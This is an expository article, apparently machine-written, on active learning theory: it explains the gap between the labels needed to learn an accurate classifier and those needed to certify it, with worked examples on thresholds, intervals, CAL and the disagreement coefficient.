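# Learning with few labels versus proving it: asymptotic and verifiable label complexity in active learning

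## What is counted when a learner chooses its own labels?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples an expert should label. The algorithm starts with a large stock of unlabelled examples, requests the label of one, and uses the answer to choose the next. In passive learning, which is more familiar, the algorithm receives labelled examples drawn at random. Both aim to produce a classifier, a rule that labels every example positive or negative, including examples that no expert has seen.

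Expert labels are expensive, so theorists judge an active learning algorithm by the number of labels it needs. This can mean the number needed for the classifier to be accurate, whether or not anyone can tell, or the number needed for the learner to also give a valid guarantee of that accuracy. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, 2008) separated the two and showed that for active learners the first is often far smaller than the second. For passive learners, the two often differ by no more than a constant factor.

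### The learning problem

Labelling data can be expensive. According to Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, labelling the approximately 15 million images in ImageNet occupied 48,940 online workers in 167 countries for more than two years. Medical images would need specialists. Unlabelled examples are often nearly free, since a program can collect web pages or recordings of speech in bulk. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) built this difference in cost into the theory. Earlier work had treated drawing a labelled example as a single operation. The paper split it into drawing an example and asking for its label, and let the learner skip the second step whenever the label would be of no use.

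Most later work uses a pool-based version of this setting, which Hanneke (2011) describes in *Activized Learning*. The learner sees a long sequence of unlabelled examples, drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and has a budget of n labels. It picks any example in the sequence, sees its label, uses that answer to pick another, and halts with a classifier before it exceeds the budget. It cannot make up its own examples. Hanneke treats the supply of unlabelled examples as inexhaustible, so he counts only labels. But the size of the pool can matter. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) constructs a problem in which a handful of labels is sufficient only if the pool is large enough to contain some rare, very informative examples, and the saving disappears with a smaller pool.

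The learner starts with only the concept class, the set of classifiers it searches. This might be all the rectangles in a plane, or all the functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute. The target is the classifier that gives the true labels, and a classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a new random example. The learner aims for an error rate of at most ε. An unlucky draw of examples can mislead any learner, so the theory allows it to fail with probability δ. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier that mislabels at most 1% of examples.

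The usual measure of a concept class's richness is its VC dimension, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line labels every point from some z upwards as positive and every point below z as negative. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. An interval classifier labels as positive whatever lies between two endpoints. Intervals can cover both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but with three points, no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

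The VC dimension, d, governs how many random labels a passive learner needs. Balcan and colleagues quote a bound of a constant times (d/ε)·log(1/δ), which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved for a particular passive algorithm. If d is infinite, no passive learner can give a guarantee that covers every target and distribution. The main theorems about active learning assume d is finite.

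They also mostly assume the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class makes no errors. The agnostic case drops that assumption. The expert may contradict herself, or the truth may be too complicated for any classifier in the class to match. The learner then tries to get its error rate within ε of that of the best classifier in the class.

Label complexity, called sample complexity in older papers, is the number of labels sufficient for a learner to reach error rate ε. Hanneke defines it as a function Λ(ε, f, P) of the desired error rate ε, the target f and the distribution P. With any budget of at least that many labels, the learner's expected error rate must be at most ε. Hanneke uses the expected error rate, without a separate δ, because the limits are then easier to handle. Two targets in the same class can require enormously different numbers of labels. The definition also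 doesn't require the learner to know when it has succeeded, so Hanneke recommends the quantity for designing and comparing algorithms, not for predicting how many labels to request in a particular application.

Label complexity remains the standard measure. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) uses it for decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about its features. The paper shows that the number of labels need only grow like a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data have a regular, grid-like structure. Without those two conditions, the number grows much faster, like a power of the dataset's size.

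### How the counts grow

Theorems in this field usually describe how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks towards zero, with the target, the distribution and δ fixed, rather than giving an exact number. They use three symbols to do this.

A label complexity of O(1/ε) is at most some constant times 1/ε. For example, a learner that needs 5/ε + 100 labels has label complexity O(1/ε) because it never needs more than 105/ε. At ε = 0.01, it needs 600 labels. Similarly, a label complexity of Ω(1/ε) is at least some positive constant times 1/ε. If a task requires at least 0.2/ε labels, its label complexity is Ω(1/ε), and the learner needs at least 20 labels at ε = 0.01 and at least 200 at ε = 0.001.

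A label complexity is o(1/ε) if its ratio to 1/ε tends to zero as ε shrinks, so that it eventually stays below any fixed fraction of 1/ε. This is a stronger statement than O(1/ε), but it does not specify where the saving begins or how fast it grows. A learner that needs 1,000·log₂(1/ε) labels meets the definition, yet at ε = 0.01 it needs about 6,600 labels, when 1/ε is only 100. At ε = 10⁻⁶ it needs about 20,000, or 2% of 1/ε. A reader who needs only modest accuracy may therefore see no saving. The function 1/(ε·log₂(1/ε)) is also o(1/ε), but its saving grows slowly, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ it is still about a twentieth of 1/ε. When the label complexity grows only like a power of log(1/ε), the improvement is called exponential, which is a much better result than o(1/ε) alone.

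The central positive result, proved by Balcan and colleagues, is that for every concept class of finite VC dimension and every distribution, some active learner has label complexity o(1/ε) for all targets in the class. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) gives a later version, due to Hanneke, in which the expected error rate after n labels is o(1/n). For some of these classes, passive learners cannot achieve this rate.

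### Finding a threshold

Thresholds are the standard example of how a learner can need fewer labels by choosing which examples to label. Suppose the examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target switches from negative to positive at 0.37.

A passive learner can collect labels for random examples and put its threshold at the smallest example labelled positive. It then errs only between 0.37 and that example. Its error rate exceeds ε exactly when none of its examples fall within ε above 0.37, which has probability (1 − ε)^m with m labels. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 0.99^m to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 labels. Nearly all of them are redundant. For example, once the learner has a positive label at 0.5, every threshold consistent with its labels makes 0.9 positive, so a label at 0.9 adds nothing.

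An active learner can use binary search, where each label halves the interval that can contain the switch. It first requests the label of an example near 0.5. The label is positive, so the switch lies below. The next label, near 0.25, is negative, and the one after that, near 0.375, is positive. After seven labels, the switch must lie between about 0.367 and 0.375, an interval of length 1/128. In general, the search takes about log₂(1/ε) labels.

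| Error rate aimed at (ε) | Random labels needed (δ = 0.05) | Labels needed by binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 14 |

Each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the passive bill by ten and adds three or four labels to the active one.

The same saving is possible with any passive algorithm. Hanneke describes a search that sorts m unlabelled examples and then locates the switch among them with at most log₂ m + 1 labels, which is ten for 512 examples. Every example to the left of the switch must be negative and every example to the right positive, so the learner can infer the remaining labels. It can then give the full set to any passive algorithm, which will do exactly as well as if an expert had labelled all m examples.

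Binary search also lets the learner certify its error rate without further labels. When the search stops, the learner has a negative example and a positive example less than 0.01 apart, and the true switch lies between them. Any threshold in that gap can disagree with the target only inside the gap, so the error rate is at most 0.0078. If the examples were not evenly spread, the learner would need to know how often a new example lands in the gap, but it could estimate that by counting unlabelled examples. A passive learner can also certify its error rate by waiting until its nearest negative and positive examples are within 0.01 of each other. For a 95% chance of getting there, it needs 473 random labels instead of 299, which is still the same order of magnitude.

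Dasgupta generalized the idea behind this certificate. The version space is the set of classifiers that agree with every label seen so far, and the distance between two classifiers is the probability that they disagree on a random example. If no two members of the version space are more than ε apart, the learner can return any of them with a guaranteed error rate of at most ε, since the target is one of them. If two members are more than ε apart, any classifier the learner returns would have an error rate above ε/2 for some target consistent with all the labels. A guarantee therefore requires enough labels to rule out at least one classifier from every pair that far apart. For a single threshold on a line, each well-placed label rules out half of the remaining candidates.

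All of this assumes the realizable case. Suppose the expert mislabels the first example, at 0.5, as negative. The search moves to the upper half, receives only positive labels from then on, and narrows to the interval between 0.5 and 0.508. Its certificate still gives an error rate below 0.01, but the true rate is about 0.13.

### The first general results

Binary search made exponential savings seem like the expected result of letting a learner choose its labels, and much of the early theory examined how far those savings extend. Cohn and colleagues proposed a rule for any concept class: ask for a label only where classifiers in the version space still disagree. They tried an approximate version on neural networks and got better accuracy with the same number of labels on three test problems, but they did not work out how many labels the rule needs in general. In 1997 Yoav Freund and colleagues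 proved exponential savings for some linear separators, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, under favourable assumptions about the data.

Dasgupta's 2005 paper gave the first general analysis of the realizable case without a prior probability over targets, and it showed that the savings from choosing labels depend on the target. In one example, the data points are spread evenly around the edge of a circle, and the concept class is all straight lines that divide the plane into a positive and a negative side. If the target splits the circle roughly in half, a few random labels will include both a positive and a negative example, and binary search then finds the two places where the line crosses the circle, so the label complexity is O(log(1/ε)). But a line can also cut off a tiny arc. Suppose the circle is divided into 1/ε separate arcs, each with probability ε, and the target makes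 just one of them negative. A label from any other arc rules out only that arc, so the learner has to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding the negative one. At ε = 0.01 that means about 50 labels, and the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does for random labels. Intervals on a line have the same problem, although they are hardly more complicated than thresholds.

Balcan and colleagues report that such examples led some researchers to conclude that active learning does not help with most problems. They attributed this conclusion to traditional analyses that counted the labels needed both to find an accurate classifier and to prove it accurate, two tasks that binary search for a threshold completes at almost the same time.

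## How can a learner be accurate and unable to show it?

For intervals, unlike thresholds, proving a classifier accurate can take many more labels than finding it. An interval can be so thin that every labeled point falls outside it, so a learner that has seen only negative labels cannot tell whether the target is a thin interval or has no positives. If the target has no positives, the learner's first guess may already be perfect, but proving it accurate still takes about 1/ε labels.

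### The two definitions

Balcan and colleagues define both counts for a learner given a budget of t labels and an allowed chance of failure δ. Each count is a function S(ε, δ, h\*), where h\* is the target. For every target in the class and every budget t ≥ S(ε, δ, h\*), the learner must do the following.

| | True label complexity | Verifiable label complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Output after at most t labels | A classifier h | A classifier h and a number ε̂ |
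| Condition, with probability at least 1 − δ | error of h ≤ ε | error of h ≤ ε̂ ≤ ε |

ε̂ is the learner's own upper bound on its error rate, which it must compute from information it has, such as the labels it requested. The verifiable definition requires this bound to be both valid and no larger than ε, because a bound of 1 is always valid but useless, and a bound of 0 is usually false.

If the error is at most ε̂ and ε̂ is at most ε, then the error is at most ε. So any number of labels that satisfies the verifiable definition also satisfies the true one, and the true label complexity is at most the verifiable one. Balcan and colleagues call their change "a subtle variation on the traditional definition", since it only drops ε̂.

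Earlier work mostly used the verifiable count in another form. A self-verifying learner receives ε instead of a budget, and stops once it has enough labels to guarantee an error rate of at most ε. The two forms are essentially equivalent, because a learner can only stop if it has a bound of at most ε on its error, and either kind of learner can be converted into the other.

A learner that outputs bounds can be turned into one that stops by running it with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until ε̂ is at most ε. The doubling multiplies the number of labels by less than four. Each run could produce a false bound, so δ has to be split among the runs, for example as δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8. Splitting δ usually adds few labels, since label counts tend to grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

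The reverse conversion runs the self-verifying learner with ε set to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until the label budget runs out. It returns the classifier from the last run that finished, with that run's ε as the error bound. If the number of labels a run uses grows like 1/ε, all the runs together use about twice as many labels as the last one. If it grows more slowly, they use at most about log₂(1/ε) times as many.

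The self-verifying form also closes a loophole. Read literally, the verifiable definition puts no condition on ε̂ while the budget is below S(ε, δ, h\*), so a learner could output ε̂ = 0 from the start and correct it later. A learner that stops at the first small ε̂ cannot make that correction. The definition is therefore meaningful only if ε̂ is a valid bound at every budget, and the lower bound below relies on this.

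### Learning an interval of width 0.1

Take the class of all intervals on the line from 0 to 1, including the empty interval, which makes every example negative. The examples are spread evenly, and the learner has as many as it wants. Balcan and colleagues use a two-phase search. The learner first requests the labels of random examples until one is positive. It then runs a binary search on each side of that example to find the interval's two endpoints.

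Suppose the target is the interval from 0.62 to 0.72. Each random label has a 10% chance of being positive, so the chance that k labels are all negative is 0.9^k, which falls below 5% at k = 29. If one of these labels is positive at 0.68, the left endpoint must lie between 0 and 0.68, and the right endpoint between 0.68 and 1. Eight more labels on each side shrink these two ranges to less than 0.004 each, so any interval consistent with the labels has an error rate below 0.01. The total is 29 + 16 = 45 labels.

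For ε = 0.0001, the first phase uses the same number of labels and each binary search takes 15, for a total of 59. Making ε 100 times smaller therefore takes only 14 more labels. By comparison, a passive learner that returns the smallest interval containing all its positive examples needs 473 random labels at ε = 0.01 and about 47,400 at ε = 0.0001.

For this target, the active learner can also certify its accuracy without further labels, as it could with a threshold, because its labels closely bound each endpoint on both sides. The same 45 or 59 labels therefore satisfy both definitions.

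The first phase can take many more labels when the interval is thinner. If the interval has width 0.001, the learner needs 2,995 random labels for a 95% chance of a positive one. For an interval of width w, Balcan and colleagues give a verifiable label complexity of O(1/w + log(1/ε)), treating δ as fixed. The 1/w term does not depend on ε, so it becomes unimportant as ε shrinks towards zero. However, the learner does not know w, so it cannot use this formula to predict how many labels it will need.

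The first phase does not need random requests. In *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning*, Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2011) let the learner request the label of any point on the line, and place the requests at 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the remaining eighths, and so on. Fifteen labels placed this way are a sixteenth apart, so at least one must fall inside an interval of width 0.1. This roughly halves the number of labels needed in the first phase and removes the 5% risk, but the number still grows like 1/w.

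### When there are no positives

Suppose the target is the empty interval, so every label the learner requests is negative. If the learner's default answer is the all-negative classifier, its error rate is zero before it requests any labels. Its true label complexity for this target is therefore zero.

The definition requires one algorithm to handle every target in the class, and the two-phase search does so with a finite label complexity for each. An algorithm that ignored its labels and always returned the all-negative classifier would also score zero here. But if the target were the interval from 0.62 to 0.72, its error rate would be 10% however many labels it received, so its label complexity for that target would be infinite at ε = 0.01.

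To certify the all-negative classifier, the learner has to rule out every interval wider than ε. For ε = 0.01, the 99 labels at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 do this, because any interval that avoids all of them is less than 0.01 wide.

| Error rate aimed at (ε) | Interval of width 0.1: labels to be accurate and certify it | No positives: labels to be accurate | No positives: labels to certify it |
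|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 999 |
| 0.0001 | 59 | 0 | 9,999 |

The first column of counts allows a 5% chance of failure, and the last column allows none. Allowing some failure in the last column would not lower its counts much, and neither would a better choice of which points to label. To see why, consider ε = 0.01 and any self-verifying learner that returns the all-negative classifier if every label it receives is negative.

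1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into 99 equal slots. Each slot is slightly wider than 0.01.
2. Give the learner a negative answer to every request, and let T be the average number of labels it requests before it stops. Each label falls in one slot, so on average the learner visits at most T of the 99 slots. There must then be at least one slot that it visits with probability at most T/99.
3. Now change the target so that it is positive on exactly that slot and negative elsewhere. Until the learner requests a label from the slot, it receives the same answers as before and makes the same choices. With probability at least 1 − T/99, it stops without ever visiting the slot and returns the all-negative classifier.
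4. That classifier is wrong on the whole slot, so its error rate is above 0.01, and the learner's guarantee is false. A self-verifying learner may fail in this way with probability at most δ. So 1 − T/99 is at most δ, which means that T is at least 99·(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 94 labels on average, so allowing it to fail 5% of the time reduces the number of labels by at most 5%. For smaller ε, the same argument with about 1/ε slots gives a lower bound of about (1 − δ)/ε.

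A learner could try to hedge by returning a thin interval instead of the all-negative classifier. Making the slots slightly wider than 2ε prevents this, because no classifier can then be within ε of both the all-negative target and a target that fills a slot. There are now about half as many slots, and the learner may also fail on the all-negative target with probability up to δ, so the bound falls to about (1 − 2δ)/(2ε), which is still Ω(1/ε).

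A larger pool of unlabelled examples would not help, because the argument holds for any number of them. Dasgupta pictures this structure, which the circle example shares, as a star with the all-negative classifier at the centre and a spoke to each interval that fills one slot. Each negative label rules out only one of these intervals.

### What the learner cannot tell apart

The difficulty arises only while the learner has not yet found a positive. After t negative labels, spaced as evenly as possible, an interval of width just under 1/(t + 1) could still fit between two of them. With 45 negative labels, the learner cannot rule out an error rate of about 2.2%, even if its actual error rate is zero. Making this bound a hundred times smaller takes about a hundred times as many labels.

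Random labels leave the learner in a similar position. Suppose it has requested 45 of them and all were negative. This is certain to happen if there are no positives, and it happens 40% of the time if the target is an interval of width 0.02. The learner returns the same all-negative classifier in both cases, with an error rate of zero if there are no positives and 2% if the target is the interval. It cannot tell from the labels which case it is in.

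The true label complexity avoids this problem because it is defined separately for each target. If there are no positives, the learner needs no labels. If the interval is 0.02 wide, it needs 149 random labels for a 95% chance of finding a positive, and 16 more to reach ε = 0.01. Both counts are correct, but the learner can't tell which one applies without knowing the target.

The search becomes much easier after the first positive label. Until then, the version space contains the empty interval and a tiny interval around each unlabelled example, so the candidates disagree about every unlabelled example. Cohn and colleagues' rule, which requests a label only where candidates disagree, therefore skips nothing and works no better than random labelling. After the first positive, the candidates disagree only between that example and the nearest negative on each side, and binary search halves those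 two ranges.

Outside information could also help a learner that has seen only negatives. Yang and colleagues show that if the learner knows the prior, which is the probability of each possible target, it can estimate the likely width of the missed interval and often stop sooner. The guarantee then holds on average over the prior, but not separately for every target.

### Why the two counts are usually close in passive learning

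For the interval from 0.62 to 0.72, a passive learner needs 473 random labels to have a 95% chance of an error rate below 0.01. It can certify that error rate only once the gaps between its outermost positives and the nearest negatives add up to less than 0.01, which takes about 773 labels. Certification still takes about 1.6 times as many labels as the target error rate ε shrinks, because both label counts are proportional to 1/ε.

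Something similar holds for most classes. Balcan and colleagues note that labeling random examples always gives a verifiable label complexity of O((d/ε)·log(1/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ)), where d is the VC dimension. But for most nontrivial problems, a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels just to be accurate. With d and δ fixed, verification therefore multiplies the number of labels a passive learner needs by at most about log(1/ε), and often by only a constant.

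Some passive algorithms are exceptions. Hanneke points out that they have a default classifier and reach the target with a constant number of labels when the target matches that default. When there are no positives, a passive learner that defaults to all-negative is, like the active learner, perfectly accurate from the start but needs about 1/ε labels to prove it. So unverifiable accuracy can also occur in passive learning, but mostly for trivial targets like this one.

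The similarity of the two passive counts explains why some standard ways of checking a classifier work badly in active learning. One is to measure the error rate on a held-out random sample of labelled examples. A passive learner has already used a similar number of labels to learn. For an active learner, as Yang and colleagues observe, the sample would have to be much larger than the number of labels used for learning, which removes much of the reduction in labels that active learning provides. An active learner that found its interval with 59 labels would need tens of thousands more to confirm an error rate of 0.0001 this way.

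Another common check is the error rate on the training examples, adjusted for the richness of the class. This works for random examples because they come from the same distribution as the examples the classifier will be used on later. An active learner chooses which examples to label, so its labeled examples don't follow that distribution. After two binary searches, many of them are crowded around the endpoints of the interval, and the others cover the rest of the line very unevenly.

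### Classes with more than one interval

Balcan and colleagues say that most classes have many hard targets, although the class of single intervals on an evenly spread line has effectively only one, the empty target.

Suppose the class contains all unions of at most two intervals, and the target is again the single interval from 0.62 to 0.72. If the learner returns the simplest classifier that fits its labels, it still reaches ε = 0.01 with 45 labels, but it can no longer certify that it has done so. A second thin interval could lie anywhere outside the one it has found, or a thin negative gap could split that interval in two. To rule out both possibilities, the learner needs a label in nearly every stretch of length ε, which takes about 100 labels at ε = 0.01 and 10,000 at ε = 0.0001. Hanneke attributes the difficulty to the learner knowing only the maximum number of intervals, not how many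 the target has.

A target with two wide intervals is easier to certify. Once the learner has found a positive in each interval and a negative between them, the class allows no third interval or additional gap. Only the four endpoints remain uncertain, and binary search can locate each with about log₂(1/ε) labels.

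## When can a learner certify its own accuracy cheaply?

A learner can certify its accuracy with few labels when each label rules out many of the classifiers it is still considering. With thresholds this happens from the first label, but with intervals only after the first positive label. Cohn and colleagues proposed a rule, later called CAL after its three designers, that turns this idea into an algorithm for any concept class. The analysis of CAL also provides the disagreement coefficient, a number that can be used to predict how many labels certification will take.

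### The CAL algorithm

CAL works through the unlabelled examples in random order and keeps track of the version space.

1. At the start, the version space is the whole concept class.
2. For each new example, the learner checks whether any two classifiers in the version space disagree about it.
3. If two of them disagree, the learner requests the label and removes every classifier that got it wrong.
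4. If they all agree, the learner skips the example.
5. When the budget runs out, the learner returns any classifier left in the version space. Its error bound is the diameter of the version space, which is the largest probability with which any two remaining classifiers disagree on a random example.

In the realizable case this bound is always valid, for the same reason as Dasgupta's certificate. Step 3 never removes the target, so the returned classifier is at most one diameter away from it. The learner can estimate the diameter from unlabelled examples alone. As with binary search, a single wrong label can make the bound false.

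CAL loses no information by skipping examples. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2015) points out that a label on which all the remaining classifiers agree would not have removed any of them. After m examples, CAL therefore has the same version space as a passive learner that received all m labels.

In the earlier example with the threshold at 0.37, a passive learner needs 473 random labels for a 95% chance of certifying an error rate of 0.01. CAL reaches the same version space from the same 473 examples but requests only about 12 labels on average, because most examples fall outside the shrinking gap around 0.37. Binary search needs seven because it queries the middle of the gap, while CAL queries the first example that lands anywhere in it.

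Cohn and colleagues originally used a simpler error bound, the probability of the region of disagreement, which is the set of examples on which at least two remaining classifiers differ. This bound is valid, but it can be much larger than the diameter. Suppose a learner of intervals has 45 evenly spaced negative labels and no positives. The diameter is 4.3%, the most that two thin intervals in different gaps can disagree. But a thin interval could lie almost anywhere, so the region of disagreement covers practically the whole line and the simpler bound is 100%.

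Step 2 can be hard to carry out because it involves every classifier that fits the labels. Cohn and colleagues note that the exact region of disagreement is awkward to represent even for rectangles in a plane. An approximation that is too large only wastes some labels, but one that is too small can leave part of the region unexamined. They demonstrated this with a learner that requested labels only where its neural network's output was between 0.1 and 0.9. The target had two positive areas, and the first random sample missed one of them. The network classified that area as clearly negative, and after ten rounds the learner had still requested no labels there. Other networks that fit the same labels would have classified the area differently, but the method used only one network.

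### The disagreement coefficient

CAL requests few labels if the region of disagreement shrinks quickly as the remaining classifiers get closer to the target. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how quickly the region shrinks.

For a target h\* and a radius r, let B(h\*, r) be the set of classifiers in the class that disagree with h\* on at most a fraction r of examples. Let DIS(B(h\*, r)) be the region on which at least two members of that set differ. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio between the probability of this region and the radius:

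θ = sup over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

If θ is 2, classifiers within 1% of the target disagree with one another on at most 2% of examples in total. If θ is 50, their disagreements can cover half of all examples.

To see how θ determines the number of labels, suppose every classifier in the version space has an error rate of at most r. CAL then requests labels only from a region with probability at most θr. Any remaining classifier with an error rate above r/2 makes all its errors inside this region, so its error rate there is at least (r/2)/(θr) = 1/(2θ). Removing all such classifiers halves r. This is an ordinary passive learning problem with a target error rate of 1/(2θ), which takes on the order of θ·d labels, up to logarithmic factors. After about log₂(1/ε) halvings, every remaining classifier is within ε/2 of the target, so the version space has diameter at most ε, which certifies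 the result.

Balcan and colleagues quote the resulting verifiable label complexity as at most θ·d·polylog(1/(εδ)), where polylog means a polynomial in the logarithm. If θ is a modest constant, certification takes exponentially fewer labels than passive learning. The learner does not need to know θ, which depends on the unknown target, because it can stop once the diameter is at most ε.

Radii much smaller than ε do not matter for reaching an error rate of ε, so analyses often take the largest ratio only over r ≥ ε. Since no probability exceeds 1, this version of θ is at most 1/ε. When θ is that large, the bound is about the same as for passive learning.

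### Thresholds and intervals

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, calculates θ for the two standard examples, with the data distributed uniformly from 0 to 1.

A threshold within distance r of a target at z lies between z − r and z + r. These thresholds disagree only in that range, which has probability 2r, so θ = 2 for every target.

For a target interval of width w, if r is smaller than w, every interval within distance r of the target has each endpoint within r of the target's. The disagreements then lie within r of the target's two endpoints, so their total probability is at most 4r and the ratio is at most 4. If r is larger than w, B(h\*, r) also includes very thin intervals anywhere on the line, because such an interval disagrees with the target only inside the two intervals, and their combined width is barely more than w. The region of disagreement is then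 the whole line, and the ratio is 1/r, which approaches 1/w as r falls towards w. So θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w.

If the target has no positives, every radius r falls under the second case. The ratio is then 1/r for arbitrarily small r, so θ is unbounded.

| Target | θ |
|---|---|
| Any threshold | 2 |
| Interval of width 0.25 or more | 4 |
| Interval of width 0.1 | 10 |
| Interval of width 0.001 | 1,000 |
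| No positives | Unbounded |

When the target has no positives and radii are restricted to r ≥ ε, θ is 1/ε, the same order as the lower bound for certifying the all-negative classifier. θ also explains why a single interval becomes hard to certify when the class allows two. Adding a thin second interval anywhere gives a classifier at almost no distance from the target, so θ is again unbounded.

The bound based on θ is too loose for thin intervals because it multiplies 1/w by a power of log(1/ε), although a learner needs about 1/w labels only once, to find the first positive. Wiener and colleagues analyse CAL more precisely by finding the smallest subset of the labelled examples that would produce the same version space. For a threshold, the negative and the positive nearest to it are enough. For an interval, four examples are enough once the learner has at least two positives. Before the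 first positive, the subset must include every negative example, because dropping any one of them would allow a thin interval there.

Wiener and colleagues prove that the number of labels CAL requests is at least the largest size this subset reaches during the run, and at most that size times logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds in terms of θ can be too high by a factor of d, the VC dimension.

### Linear separators and decision trees

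Linear separators have a small θ if their boundaries pass through the centre of the data. When the examples are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where d is also the VC dimension of these separators, Hanneke reports that θ is between (π/4)·√d and π·√d for every target. In 100 dimensions, that is between about 8 and 31. CAL can therefore certify its accuracy on any of these targets with about d^1.5 labels, times a power of log(1/ε).

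The square root comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Separators close to the target disagree only in a thin band around its boundary. Most of the sphere's surface lies within about 1/√d of any such boundary, so a band of a given width contains more of the data as d grows.

The boundary must pass through the centre so that every target splits the data in half. Without this condition, a separator can cut off a tiny cap anywhere on the sphere, and a target with no positives then has an unbounded θ, as with intervals.

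The exact distribution matters less. Hanneke shows that if a new distribution gives every set of examples between half and twice its old probability, θ changes by at most a factor of four.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues gave the first explicit bounds on θ for decision trees in 2026. If the n data points lie on a regular grid and no path in a tree tests the same feature twice, θ is at most on the order of (ln n)^h, where h is the maximum tree height.

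Both conditions prevent a tree from isolating a thin slice of the data. If a path can test the same feature twice, a tree can select a single layer of the grid by testing whether a value is at least 5 and then at most 5. Every point belongs to some layer, so the region of disagreement near the all-negative tree covers most of the data, and θ is at least of order n^(1/k) with k features. If the points lie along a diagonal line instead of filling a grid, a tree can isolate any single point by testing two different features once each. θ is then of order n, and the problem is essentially that of finding a thin interval.

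The label count in their main result has a factor of (ln n)^(2h+2), partly because their algorithm also handles data that no tree fits perfectly. For trees of height 2, this factor is (ln n)^6, which is about 7 million when n, the number of points, is 1 million. The factor falls below n only when n exceeds about 24 million, even ignoring the bound's other factors. So the result establishes how the number of labels grows but does not guarantee a saving on a dataset of ordinary size.

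### Knowing which targets are likely

When θ is large, a learner that knows the prior over targets may still be able to stop early. Suppose that with 50% probability the target has no positives, and otherwise the positives form a randomly placed interval whose width is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A learner that has received only negative labels can then calculate the average width of the interval it may have missed, counting a target with no positives as width zero. Once this average is at most ε, the learner can return the all-negative classifier. The table compares the number of evenly spaced negative labels needed to reach this point with the number needed to rule out every interval wider than ε.

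| Error rate aimed at (ε) | Negative labels without the prior | Negative labels with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 40 |

The guarantee with the prior is weaker because it averages over targets. After 40 negative labels, there is a 98.8% chance that the target has no positives and the classifier is perfect. In the other 1.2% of cases, the learner has missed an interval, and its error rate averages 0.8%, about 80 times ε. The overall average error rate is just below 0.0001.

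Yang and colleagues prove that a prior helps in this way for every concept class of finite VC dimension d. For every data distribution and every prior, their self-verifying learner has an expected error rate of at most ε and requests o(1/ε) labels on average. Both averages are over the random target as well as the random examples. The known bounds for passive learners with the same prior are of order d/ε. For thresholds with a uniform prior, every passive learner needs at least order 1/ε labels.

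The proof starts with an active learner that takes a label budget and doesn't guarantee its accuracy. For each target, this learner's expected error rate after n labels is o(1/n). Since the prior is known, a computer can draw simulated targets from it, run the learner on them, and find the smallest budget for which the average error rate is at most ε, all without using real labels. The learner then runs once on the real problem with that budget. Its guarantee comes from the simulated average, and no step checks the classifier it returns.

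The size of the saving depends on the prior. For intervals, Yang and colleagues show that no single o(1/ε) function bounds the number of labels needed under every prior. For any such function, they can construct a prior over thin intervals that requires more labels than the function's value at arbitrarily small ε.

A wrong prior can make the guarantee false. Suppose the learner in the table has a target error rate of ε = 0.0001, but the intervals are always 0.01 wide and still occur half of the time. The learner stops after 40 negative labels, which don't reveal that the prior is wrong, and misses about 60% of these intervals. Its average error rate is therefore about 0.003, which is 30 times the guaranteed rate.

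If the assumed prior is wrong, the average error rate can exceed ε by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and true priors give to the same set of targets. When ε is 0.0001, this difference must also be about 0.0001 or less for the guarantee to remain roughly correct.

*Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) studies greedy learners, which choose one example at a time to maximize some measure of usefulness. It proves that they perform similarly under the assumed and true priors if the two priors are close and the measure is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the prior. The result covers generalized binary search, which tries to halve the remaining candidate hypotheses with each label. It also applies to a mixture of several candidate priors if the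 mixture is close to the true prior.

A learner that faces a long series of tasks may be able to estimate the prior from them. If the targets are independent draws from the same prior, d random labels per task contain enough information to identify that prior as the number of tasks grows.

### Asking for a counterexample

Most of the labels needed to certify an interval go toward finding a first positive example, which an expert may be able to find directly. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues give the example of a hate speech filter in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016). A random batch of text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but a simple web search quickly produces examples.

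They therefore let the learner ask a second kind of question, called SEARCH. The learner presents its version space, and the expert either returns a labelled example that every classifier in that space gets wrong or reports that none exists.

The LARCH algorithm uses SEARCH and ordinary label requests. It works with increasingly rich classes, starting with only the all-negative classifier, then single intervals, then unions of two intervals, and so on. If the expert returns a counterexample, the learner moves to the simplest class that fits all its labels and runs CAL there. If the expert reports none, the learner runs CAL again with half the previous error allowance. It stops when there is no counterexample and the allowance is at most ε.

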